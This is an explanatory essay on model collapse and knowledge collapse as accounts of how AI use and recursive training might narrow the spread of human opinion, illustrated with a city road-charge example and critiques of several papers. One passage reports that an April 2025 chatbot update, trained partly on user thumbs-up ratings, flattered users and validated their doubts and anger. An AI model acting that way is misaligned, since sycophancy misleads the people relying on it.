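# Model collapse and knowledge collapse as models of how AI narrows human opinion

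## The loop between people and models, and the analogy in question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people write and from people's ratings of their answers. People read those answers in turn, and some of what they read influences what they think and write. Model collapse and knowledge collapse are two accounts of how this exchange could reduce variety. Model collapse is the loss of variety or accuracy in successive models when developers train each one on the output of earlier ones. Rare content tends to disappear first. Knowledge collapse is the narrowing of what people collectively know when AI makes some knowledge so much easier to get than the rest that they stop looking for the rest.

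Together, model collapse and knowledge collapse describe a loop between models and people, which several researchers now use to think about what AI may do to human opinion. Whether the analogy applies to opinion is an open question, partly because researchers still disagree about model collapse itself. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict, and argued that developers can readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios.

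### Opinion as a distribution

Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers to enter its centre. Sixty percent of residents want a charge all day, 30% want one only at rush hour, and 10% want none. Those three shares are the distribution of opinion on the question. Survey researchers build a distribution in much the same way. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with Asian public opinion, counts each respondent fully toward the option he or she chose, then applies demographic weights to make the total more representative. The tail is the low-probability end of the distribution, here the 10% who want no charge.

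An average needs a scale, so score "never" as 0, "rush hour" as 1 and "all day" as 2. The mean is then 1.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.45, and half of it comes from the 10% in the tail because they sit furthest out. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, read the variance as the extent to which two people picked at random are likely to differ. They also warned that the mean reveals nothing about a distribution's shape. Here is the same city after three different changes:

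| | All day | Rush hour | Never | Mean | Variance | Inverse Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| After narrowing | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| After a shift of the average | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| After polarization | 75% | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

The last column is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen residents give the same answer, which equals the number of equally popular views that would produce that much agreement. Narrowing removes the tail but leaves the mean unchanged. The shift moves the city from mostly supporting the charge to mostly opposing it, without reducing variety.

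According to *Public Ideological Polarization* (2025), polarization is greatest when views gather at opposing extremes with little in between, and when people's positions on one issue go with their positions on many others. In the table, the variance rises while the number of views falls, so a researcher who tracked only the variance would report that the city had become more diverse just after it lost its compromise position. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine senses of the word. In one of them, coverage, a society is polarized because it occupies so few of the possible positions. For that sense, Bramson and colleagues recommend measures like the inverse Simpson index, which also work for answers with no natural order, where a variance would be meaningless.

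### One turn of the loop

A developer trains a model on what the city's residents have written about the charge and on their ratings of earlier answers. Suppose the model sharpens, meaning it gives common answers more often than they appear in its training data. It recommends the all-day charge 80% of the time, the rush-hour charge 18% and no charge 2%. Every resident asks it once. One in four adopts the answer they get, and the others keep their view. Opinion in the city is now 65% for the all-day charge, 27% for the rush-hour charge and 8% for no charge. The residents then write posts, rate answers and fill in surveys, and the developer trains the next model on all of this.

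If the model had given the three answers in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, the same amount of copying would have left the city where it started, apart from random variation. The new training data may also contain no machine-written sentences, since residents could have typed every word. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, put the problem "one step upstream, in people". Developers can keep the corpus clean by filtering out synthetic text, keeping archives from before AI, or paying for new human writing, but none of these measures restores the independence of the people who write it. This seems to slightly understate the value of archives, which do preserve independent views, though only on questions that people were already discussing. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, add that the social half of the loop can run even if nobody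 ever retrains a model.

Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that AI helped write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year, and up to 24% of the text of corporate ones. These figures concern wording, and people who use a chatbot to polish a paragraph have not necessarily changed their opinions. An experiment they cite bears more directly on opinion. People wrote with a model set up to favour one side of a debate, and this changed both the arguments they made and the attitudes they reported afterwards. The evidence on everyday decisions is thin. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, which do not establish that people widely adopt AI judgments without checking them. The one-in-four rate in the example is invented, and nobody has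 a good measured figure to replace it.

### What people supply

People provide other training signals besides text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbot. Developers take a pretrained base model and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, its answers receive scores from various sources, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely.

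Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can be one of those scores. OpenAI added them in an update of April 25, 2025, and the updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Its early assessment was that the clicks had helped weaken the main reward signal, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is a very direct example of a loop through ratings, but it isn't obviously an example of narrowing, because a model that repeats each user's own view might well keep the city's 10% at 10%.

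Surveys are a slower route. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to prompts where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. OpenAI used the preferences that participants shared to revise its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. Models had written all four answers that each participant saw per prompt, so the rankings record choices among model outputs. Participants could say more in the criteria they wrote and rated, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published in *CoVal* in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. The core version keeps at most four that are highly rated and mutually compatible, and *CoVal* notes that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny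 in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core list includes neither, so the researchers' filtering removed both views without anyone having to copy a chatbot.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model be as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. A missing minority matters a great deal under this aim, though it may matter little for a model that only has to get facts right. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests pursuing the aim by training on more text from that population or on its survey answers. It also observes that the usual preference training fits an average and so treats disagreement as noise. Both suggested methods depend on what people write or answer, and a developer has no other way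 to find out that 10% of a city would never charge drivers. If AI use has already reduced that 10% to 8%, a model that matches the new survey perfectly will meet the aim while reproducing the loss.

### How the two ideas came together

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse in 2023. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) examines what it calls "the inverse of this concern", which is what happens to a society's knowledge when AI discounts some of it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans. Peterson also thought that common beliefs might gain ground in the public mind and in training data together, while "long-tail" ideas fade from both. But he noted that people can look for information they are missing, whereas models cannot choose what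 data they train on.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put beliefs and values into the full circle: models learn them from people, return them in conversation, and absorb them again in strengthened form. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models people and AI systems that learn from one online archive and write to it. Then, in May 2026, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, argued that the decline of human thinking and the decline of models under recursive training are one process, and wrote it down with three variables: human cognition H, data quality Q and model capability M. With their formulas for the harmful side effects of AI use written in, each line gives one variable's rate of change over time:

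$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H + a(1-u) - buH$$
$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = r_Q + cH - d\alpha uM$$
$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r_M + eQ - f\beta\alpha uM$$

Here u, between 0 and 1, is how much of their thinking people hand over to AI. Cognition grows when people do the work themselves and decays when they don't. Better thinking improves the data, which makes models more capable. But content drift, αuM, lowers data quality, and it rises with both reliance and model capability. Synthetic data, βαuM, grows in proportion to this drift and holds back model capability. The three r terms stand for outside help such as education, curation and technical innovation. Wu and colleagues find three regimes as reliance rises: joint growth, a fragile balance, and, past a critical threshold, a degenerate state in which cognition and data quality fall while the model settles at a low-diversity equilibrium.

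The equations do not produce the bifurcation that Wu and colleagues describe, a threshold where the good equilibrium loses its stability and a bad one takes over. For any fixed u above zero, with positive coefficients, the system is linear and has exactly one equilibrium, which is always stable. (Its eigenvalues are −bu and the two roots of λ² + fβαuλ + deαu = 0, and all of them have negative real parts.) With a and b set to 1 and no outside help, cognition settles at (1 − u)/u, which falls smoothly as u rises. It is 3 when u is 0.25, 1 when u is 0.5 and a third when u is 0.75. The critical value in the simulation is just the point where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most. The equations also do not quite close the loop between people and models. Neither Q nor M appears in the equation for H, and the modeller sets u by hand, so a better model does not lead anyone to rely on it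 more.

Wu and colleagues fairly call the work "intentionally minimal and conceptual", and it is useful as a diagram of the loop. It has a more basic gap as a model of opinion, because it treats data quality as a single number, which cannot represent a 60, 30 and 10 split of opinion. Also, in the degenerate regime, the model's output moves closer to what humans write while drifting away from the world. The question of the city charge has no factual answer to drift away from, and closeness to what people think is the goal of distributional pluralism.

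### Five premises

For the loop to do to opinion what recursive training can do to a model's output, five things have to be true:

1. Model answers are narrower than human opinion.
2. People copy more than they add.
3. AI-shaped views replace independent sources, which are not kept alongside them.
4. Developers train on AI-shaped answers as if they were independent.
5. Lost views do not return.

Two of these, narrow answers and a surplus of copying, are enough to cause a dip in variety, as in the city after one turn. The other three are needed for the dip to deepen with each generation of models and then persist.

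Decent early evidence suggests that models give narrow answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the probabilities a model assigns to the options in an opinion survey tend to concentrate on one or two of them. When researchers instead ask the model to state percentages for a group, the distribution is closer to the human one. A model can therefore contain information about the spread of opinion that doesn't reach a person who asks for advice and gets one answer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) likewise reports far less conceptual diversity in aligned models than in human populations.

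Copying is harder to judge because its effect depends on what people contribute themselves. In the example, the other three-quarters of residents added nothing. Real residents might propose exempting nurses or charging by vehicle weight, and a small stream of such ideas could offset a good deal of imitation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that varied prompts, culturally diverse models, personalised systems and distrust of algorithms may weaken homogenization. In the mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), authors and their personalised language models keep updating each other, and diversity need not vanish as long as each language model retains a part specific to its author.

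The effect on independent sources may matter most. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, observes that every remedy that works against model collapse brings in information from outside the loop, either human data (old or new) or the work of verifiers and curators. The theory treats that supply as given, but the people who would write the new text increasingly consult the models instead of finding things out themselves. A resident who asks a chatbot as well as her neighbours gains a source, but if she stops asking the neighbours, she replaces many sources with one.

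The fourth premise is that developers and users both mistake repeated opinions for new evidence. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers wrongly treat human preference data as a source of truth that the model has not influenced, while users take the model for an objective third party. Better detection of AI text would not fix this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies of all time and then writes the article unaided. A detector would classify the article as human-written, even though its substance came from the model.

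A line of models trained only on its own output cannot recover a view once that view's share reaches zero, though Le notes that fresh data can restore it, much as migrants restore a rare trait to a small population. Human knowledge can also vanish for very long periods; Peterson's example is the Roman recipe for concrete. But opinions are often easier to reinvent than recipes. A delivery driver who faces the charge every morning can arrive at "never" without reading it anywhere, but a view that rests on an old text or a small community's practice cannot be reinvented this way.

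## How tails disappear when models train on model output

When each model in a series trains on the previous one's output, a rare view can disappear even if no step is biased against it. Suppose 1% of the city's residents want to close the centre to all cars, and a developer trains a model on 100 posts chosen at random from everything residents have written. Each post has a 99% chance of expressing some other view, so the chance that none of the 100 expresses this one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model that reproduces the views in its training posts in exact proportion will never suggest closing the centre, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

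### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) treats statistical approximation error as the main cause of model collapse. This error arises because every training set is finite, and it vanishes as the sample size approaches infinity.

They add two secondary errors that more data would not fix. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple to match the shape of the data. If half the residents want a £20 charge, half want none, and the developer fits a single bell curve to their answers, the curve will peak at £10, which nobody asked for. By itself, this error happens only once, since the next bell curve can copy the first one perfectly. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can settle on a poor fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

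In practice, it's often hard to tell which error caused a loss. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) describes systems that translated the English "president" as the masculine *président* too often, which reflected an imbalance in their training data. In her experiments with colleagues, repeated training eliminated the feminine plural *présidentes*.

Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. In the example of the 100 posts, late collapse will eventually occur, because chance will at some point produce a set of 100 that all express the same view, and every later post will then express it too. Each view's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, so support for closing the centre has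 a 1% chance of becoming the only view left.

### Neutral drift

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century. In their Wright–Fisher model, a population has a fixed size, each generation consists of random copies of the one before, and no gene variant has an advantage. Rare variants disappear by chance, which geneticists call neutral drift. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the Wright–Fisher model exactly describes what happens when a language model learns only how often each word occurs and its output replaces the whole corpus.

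Drift raises or lowers a view's share at random, without changing the average. If one post in 100 proposes closing the centre, the next 100 posts will contain an average of one such proposal, with none 37% of the time, one 37%, two 18%, and three or more 8%. By contrast, the "never" camp fell from 10% to 8% in one turn of the loop because the model gave that answer less often than residents did. Drift is weaker when model output replaces only part of the corpus. In Riis's equations, if the developer replaces half the posts and the new half leaves out the proposal, the proposal's share drops from 1% to 0.5%, and it can still recover.

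Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast the losses come. Each mention of a view produces a random number of copies in the next corpus, one on average, and the view is gone when every mention's line of copies has died out. For a view with λ mentions that make up a small part of a large corpus, this gives

$$P(\text{gone after } k \text{ generations}) \approx e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

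where g_k always lies between 1/k and 3/k. Putting numbers into the formula gives the following chances that a view has disappeared:

| Mentions in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

A view's risk of being lost to drift depends on how many times it appears, and the size of the corpus matters only because it affects that number. A view mentioned once has the same 37% risk of disappearing in the next generation whether the corpus has a hundred posts or a hundred million. But a view that appears in 1% of a million posts has 10,000 mentions, and drift would need tens of thousands of generations to remove it.

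Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that total collapse, where only one item survives, poses virtually no present threat. The expected time until total collapse is proportional to the size of the corpus multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They estimate that there are around a quadrillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) of public text, and infer that developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. I think this is right about total collapse, but a rare view, such as a village's objection to a bypass that appears in only two local newsletters, could still disappear much sooner. The calculation also implies that if a view held by 10% of a large city goes missing, drift is unlikely to be the cause.

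Fresh data can quickly undo losses from drift, as migration can in a population's genes. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts come directly from residents, 1% of whom still want to close the centre. Each new batch then has a 26% chance of containing the proposal, so if it vanishes, it should return in about four generations. This only works if those residents keep holding the view and writing it down.

### Testing drift on trained models

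Le tested the drift account on models simple enough to allow exact counting, mainly trigram models, which pick each word based on the two before it. Le trained the first generation on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation learned from a corpus of the same size, made up of the previous model's output, sometimes mixed with sentences newly drawn from the book. Le ran each condition five times, with 12 generations per run, then counted the rare words, meaning those outside the book's 1,000 most common, and compared the count with that of the first corpus.

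For the prediction, Le dispensed with the language model and drew words at random according to their counts in the previous corpus, plus the fresh sentences where there were any. This procedure has no free parameter, so there was nothing to adjust to make it fit. Le also ran a version of the experiment on OPT-125m, a small neural language model from Meta:

| What each generation trains on | Trigram model on Darwin, 12 generations | Drift prediction for the trigram model | OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, 10 generations |
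|---|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| 10% fresh text | 49% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh text | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| Output only, random half kept | 20% | – | 57% |
| Output only, most likely half kept | 24% | – | 5% |

The trigram results for *Moby-Dick* are almost the same, and the prediction was within three percentage points in every generation for both books. Some agreement is expected because a trigram model is built from word counts, but the results show that sampling alone is enough to explain the loss. A modest amount of fresh text preserves many rare words because the copied text retains some from earlier fresh batches. With 30% fresh text, the fresh sentences alone contained only 40% as many rare words as the first corpus, but the copied text raised the total to 75%.

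Counts of surviving words, however, probably understate the loss of ideas, because a rare word can remain after every sentence that made sense of it is gone. By the twelfth generation of training on model output alone, the Darwin model was producing text like "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". Riis makes the related point that phrases become impossible to regenerate before the individual words in them disappear.

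Trained only on model output, OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected under drift. Le attributes the difference to restarting every generation from the original OPT-125m, which had already learned from a huge body of text and so kept reintroducing words that the corpus had lost. Le tested this explanation on abstracts of computational linguistics papers written after OPT's original training. With 30% fresh text, lines of models that carried their own weights forward became much worse at predicting rare words than lines that restarted from the original weights. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) is consistent with this, describing a GPT model of the same size that carried its weights forward. The model's diversity fell almost to zero without real data, but training stayed stable when real data made up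 a tenth of each training set.

A view lost from a model's latest training data can still return if the model learned about it from its original training data. A chatbot whose latest data never mention closing the city centre to cars could still propose it, because its original data described car-free centres elsewhere. Such a return is less likely if the view was also rare in the original data, or if it concerns a dispute that began later.

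Shumailov and colleagues had used the same small OPT model. They prompted each generation with passages from Wikipedia and trained the next on its continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Their models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of drift from those of preferring likely text.

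In *Break Step* (September 2026), Liu and Han trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. Within three generations, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences in its output fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The cause was a setting that made the sampling software use the same random numbers for every prompt in every generation, so it kept favoring the same phrases. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own random numbers, the proportion stayed above 0.99. Most of the eight models they tested then drifted slowly, as theory predicts, though three became incoherent while still scoring well on diversity. The fastest collapses in the literature may therefore be weak evidence about drift.

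Their result also shows how much the 37% figure depends on the posts being independent. If all 100 posts repeated the view of one randomly chosen resident, the chance of missing the 1% view would be 99%.

### Filters and selection

Developers usually filter synthetic text before training on it, and filtering can do far more damage than drift. When Le generated twice as much text as needed from OPT-125m and kept the half that the model rated most probable, only 5% of the rare words survived ten generations. Discarding half at random left 57%, about the same as no filter. The model's writing was also less varied with the likelihood filter, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 with the random filter.

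Trigram models changed little under a filter based on their own likelihoods, but their coverage of rare words fell to 2% or 3% when Le kept the sentences that most resembled human text. Rare content resembles other human writing less than common content does, so this filter removes it even though resemblance seems like a sensible test of quality. Le also tried favouring rare words, which preserved 56% of them on Darwin but made the model worse at predicting human text, because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

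Geneticists would call this selection. Unlike drift, it has a direction, and a bigger corpus doesn't prevent it. Suppose 10% of posts oppose any charge, and a filter keeps them half as often as other posts. After ten generations, they will make up about 0.01% of the corpus, whether it contains a thousand posts or a billion. Deployed models can produce the same effect without a filter if they sharpen the distribution they learned.

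Selection can shift a distribution without steadily narrowing it. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. In their model of the result, selection cuts more from one tail than the other, and the average moves by a steady amount each generation while the variance stabilises. The equivalent for opinion would be a shift in the average view, which can be just as troubling as narrowing but needs a different measurement to detect.

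Filtering a model's output before training on it can help. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations, using 50,000 passages per generation. Rare forms disappeared first, at rates that closely followed the way people drop irregular forms as they learn and pass on a language. Without a filter, the models expressed similar meanings in similar sentence structures more consistently for about three generations, then less consistently than at the start. Keeping a random 70% of passages didn't prevent this decline, but keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of comprehension, coherence and summarization did.

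Riis reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that publishing whatever is typical makes text shallower, while selecting for correctness, quality or novelty can preserve richer structure. Both results depend on having a standard other than typicality. Such a standard is easy enough to find for a mathematical proof or a summary, but no test can establish the correct view on charging drivers. A developer who filters opinions will probably use resemblance or popularity instead, unless they set out to protect minority views.

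### Which definition of collapse concerns opinion

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their eight definitions of model collapse from 28 papers:

- Error on real data rises catastrophically.
- Error rises at all.
- Error grows without limit over the generations.
- Variance shrinks towards zero.
- The usual relationship between performance and the amount of training data changes.
- Whole clusters of the real data (its "modes") vanish or blur together.
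- The tails vanish.
- Models start producing content that has no counterpart in the real data.

Different definitions of model collapse have caused disagreements. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted the increase as collapse, while another group concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing.

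Shumailov and colleagues also shift between definitions. They define model collapse in terms of lost tails and lost resemblance to the original data, but one of their main theorems concerns a bell curve that a modeller repeatedly fits to its own samples. The theorem establishes that the variance goes to zero and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the curve's average drifts, not because tails are missing. Expected error can also grow for reasons other than lost variety. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show that if the modeller already knows the average and estimates only the variance, almost every run ends with no variety, yet the expected squared error still goes to infinity because a few runs end up with enormous variances.

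The disappearance of the tails is the most important definition of collapse for opinion, and Vanmassenhove also adopts it for language. Vanishing clusters matter when many people hold the lost view. Variance is a less reliable measure, since it rose when the city lost its compromise position. Average error is even worse, because a model that never suggests closing the centre misrepresents only one resident in a hundred.

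The most reassuring forecasts about model collapse concern increases in error, the kinds of collapse that matter least for opinion. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will neither explode nor grow without limit, largely because developers keep old data alongside the new. But they also expect some real tails and clusters to be lost, and they don't know how much or how quickly. To their knowledge, nobody has worked out how the kinds of collapse not defined by error depend on whether developers keep old data.

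Even a count of surviving views can mislead if the categories are broad. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of fresh and synthetic pictures of clothing and accessories. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise added between rounds had pushed other items into the bag category and scattered the real bags away from its centre. The share of "never" in a city's posts could likewise stay at 10% long after the delivery drivers' reasons for saying it had disappeared from them.

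## How cheap AI answers can narrow what people know

People can stop encountering rare knowledge even while it still exists in print. The delivery drivers' reasons for opposing the city charge may all be in a 300-page consultation report, but a resident who can get a two-paragraph summary from a chatbot is unlikely to read it. Peterson's model of knowledge collapse centers on this choice between a source that is easy to use but covers only what is commonly known and one that takes more effort but covers everything. He compares relying on the easier source to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is the easiest place to look.

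### What counts as knowledge collapse

Peterson's informal definition of knowledge collapse includes a narrowing of both the available information and people's sense of what is available and useful. An appendix defines broad historical knowledge as everything that human communities have ever held in common, available current knowledge as what people today could find if they tried, and working knowledge as what comes to mind. For example, a team of biologists with access to every record could list far more animals than a one-day survey of everyone on Earth would turn up. The epistemic horizon is what a community considers possible to know and worth knowing. In these terms, knowledge collapse is the progressive narrowing of working knowledge and the epistemic horizon relative to broad historical knowledge.

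By this definition, the drivers' reasons are lost once nobody thinks of them or considers them worth looking up, even if the report stays on the council's website. Peterson also counts beliefs as knowledge whether or not they are true, so the definition covers opinions.

The appendix adds a much stricter mathematical definition, in which the variance of knowledge approaches zero until all knowledge is concentrated at a single point. A society could meet the informal definition for centuries without coming close to the mathematical one. For the simulation, Peterson uses a third definition and defines collapse as a large and increasing distance between public knowledge and the truth, caused by thinning tails.

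### How the model works

The model represents the truth as a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal curve. Common knowledge is near the middle and rare knowledge is in the tails. Peterson calls this "simply a metaphor".

The simulation has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, a person can buy a draw from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI draw, or buy nothing. AI draws come from the same curve but exclude everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 42% of the curve.

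Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent draws from both sources. The method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump at each draw and adds the bumps together to make a smooth curve. Peterson then measures how far this curve p is from the true curve q with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2 dx}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For the city's three options, a sum replaces the integral. The narrowing of opinion from 60, 30 and 10 to 50, 50 and 0 gives a distance of 0.25. The shift in average opinion, which changed the split from 60, 30 and 10 to 10, 30 and 60, gives 0.46, although variety stayed the same. A large distance therefore doesn't prove narrowing in general, but it indicates narrowing in Peterson's model because the AI source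 cuts both tails equally and leaves the average where it was.

A person's payoff depends on how much their draw improves public knowledge:

$$I = H(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{true}}) - H(p_{\text{after}}, p_{\text{true}})$$

If a draw reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, the payoff is 0.1 multiplied by a factor that varies from person to person. Peterson compares this to a patent, which rewards an inventor for a contribution that also benefits everyone else. Unlike a patent office, the public gives every draw equal weight, including those that move it away from the truth, because nobody has time to evaluate every claim.

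Nobody knows what a draw will be worth before buying it. Everyone sees what the previous round's draws paid, and they use this to update their estimate of each source's value. The preprint gives the update rule as

$$\hat{v}_t = \hat{v}_{t-1} + \eta\,(\hat{v}_{t-1} - I_{t-1})$$

where v̂ is the estimated value and η is the learning rate. The sign in the brackets looks wrong. Suppose people expect a source to pay 0.10, it pays 0.06, and η is 0.05. The formula raises their estimate to 0.102, when a disappointing result should lower it to 0.098. Swapping the two terms in the brackets fixes this. It is probably a misprint, since faster learning brings public knowledge closer to the truth in the simulation, which would be strange if people learned backwards.

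People have a reason to restore neglected knowledge, because when the tails are thin, a draw from them improves public knowledge a lot and earns a high payoff. But someone who pays full price has a 58% chance of drawing from the range that AI already covers, and the full source is worth choosing only if its average benefit exceeds its extra cost. The cheaper AI gets, the more public knowledge has to deteriorate before anyone finds it worthwhile to repair. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* develops this incentive problem further, in a model where people's efforts to learn also add to a shared stock of general knowledge.

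As *RAG Collapse* points out, similar narrowing happens without AI when writers all read the same sources or rely on Google's top results, though AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

### What the simulations found

In the default version, η is 0.05 and a new generation of people arrives every ten rounds. Peterson reports these distances after nine generations:

| Price of an AI draw | Distance from the truth | Ratio to the first row | Ratio printed in the preprint | Spread of a bell curve at this distance |
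|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a full draw | 0.09 | 1 | – | 83% |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 64% |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 41% |

The last column converts each distance into a percentage of the true curve's standard deviation. For example, a bell curve with the right average and 64% of that standard deviation would be 0.22 away from the true curve. The percentages are only a rough guide because public knowledge in the simulation isn't exactly bell-shaped.

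The printed ratios don't match the distances. Rounding could explain the 2.3, which also appears in the abstract of the version Peterson published in *AI & Society* in 2025. It can't explain the 3.2, which would require a distance of about 0.29 instead of 0.40. At least one of the preprint's numbers must be wrong, and the only reason to trust the distances more than the ratios is that they fit the general pattern of his graphs.

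Slow learning does little harm when the AI discount is small, and faster learning can make up for a large one. Thicker tails make the damage worse, mainly when AI is more than 30% cheaper. The effect also depends heavily on the cutoff. When the cutoff is two standard deviations, AI leaves out only about 5% of the curve, and Peterson describes the effect as minimal. His striking results therefore apply to an AI source that omits much of what there is to know, far more than the views of a small minority.

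Peterson recommends that for every hundred people who read a summary of a book, somebody should read the book itself. In his own model, this would achieve very little. If one draw in 100 came from the full distribution, the tails would make up on average about 0.4% of public knowledge, compared with their true share of 42%. He hopes the reader would tell others what the summary distorted, but that would work only if the public gave her more weight than it gave each person who read only the summary.

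### Why generational turnover matters

Without turnover, the two sources never change, which limits the damage. Suppose everyone buys only AI draws. If a source leaves out a share m of the true curve and scales up the rest, its distance from the truth is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{1-m}}$$

When m is 42%, the distance is 0.49, or somewhat less once the estimate smooths the edges of the cut. Public knowledge will stay at about that distance no matter how many rounds pass. Peterson finds the same pattern, in which the tails beyond the cutoff get thinner but the distribution is stable and doesn't collapse.

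Generational turnover changes the sources themselves. Each new generation assumes that public knowledge is representative of all there is to know, so it draws from a curve with the same spread as public knowledge, which may be narrower than the truth. The AI cutoff depends on the new standard deviation, so it moves inwards too. Even people who search without AI now look only as far as their predecessors' knowledge suggests they should, so they can't easily recover what an earlier generation lost.

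Cutting off everything beyond 0.75 standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve leaves 42% of its original spread. If everyone relied on AI and each generation started from the last one's knowledge, the losses would compound, leaving 17% of the spread after two generations and less than 0.05% after nine. In the simulation, people take enough draws from the full distribution to prevent a loss this drastic.

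It's less clear that the simulated losses keep growing. The distance jumps when Peterson introduces generational turnover, but it makes little difference whether a new generation arrives every 3 rounds or every 20. Over 100 rounds, those intervals produce about 33 generations and 5 generations respectively. If each generation lost the same proportion of what it inherited, 33 generations should lose far more than 5. Peterson doesn't explain the result, which fits a large initial loss better than a steady decline towards zero.

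Peterson gives two interpretations of turnover. In the first, the generations are people, who assume that their predecessors would have kept anything valuable. He notes that some early Christian thinkers, such as Basilides, are known only through texts denouncing them, because scribes didn't copy the originals. In the second, the generations are layers of AI use. A person might read an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI, so several generations could pass quickly.

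The second interpretation explains why AI answers might get narrower, but not why the full source would. When an AI summarizes a summary of a consultation report, the original report doesn't change, and residents can still read it. The full source can narrow only if people also stop keeping the report or stop suspecting that it contains anything worth reading.

### Applying the model to opinion

Peterson builds the AI cutoff into the model, so people who rely on AI predictably end up with thinner tails. The more informative result is that the rewards for finding rare knowledge only partly reverse this thinning. In an early simulation by Qiu and colleagues, the result also came from the setup. Users and an AI tutor updated a shared knowledge base, which collapsed into one topic only because it kept just the first 100 items. When the researchers removed that limit, the lock-in disappeared.

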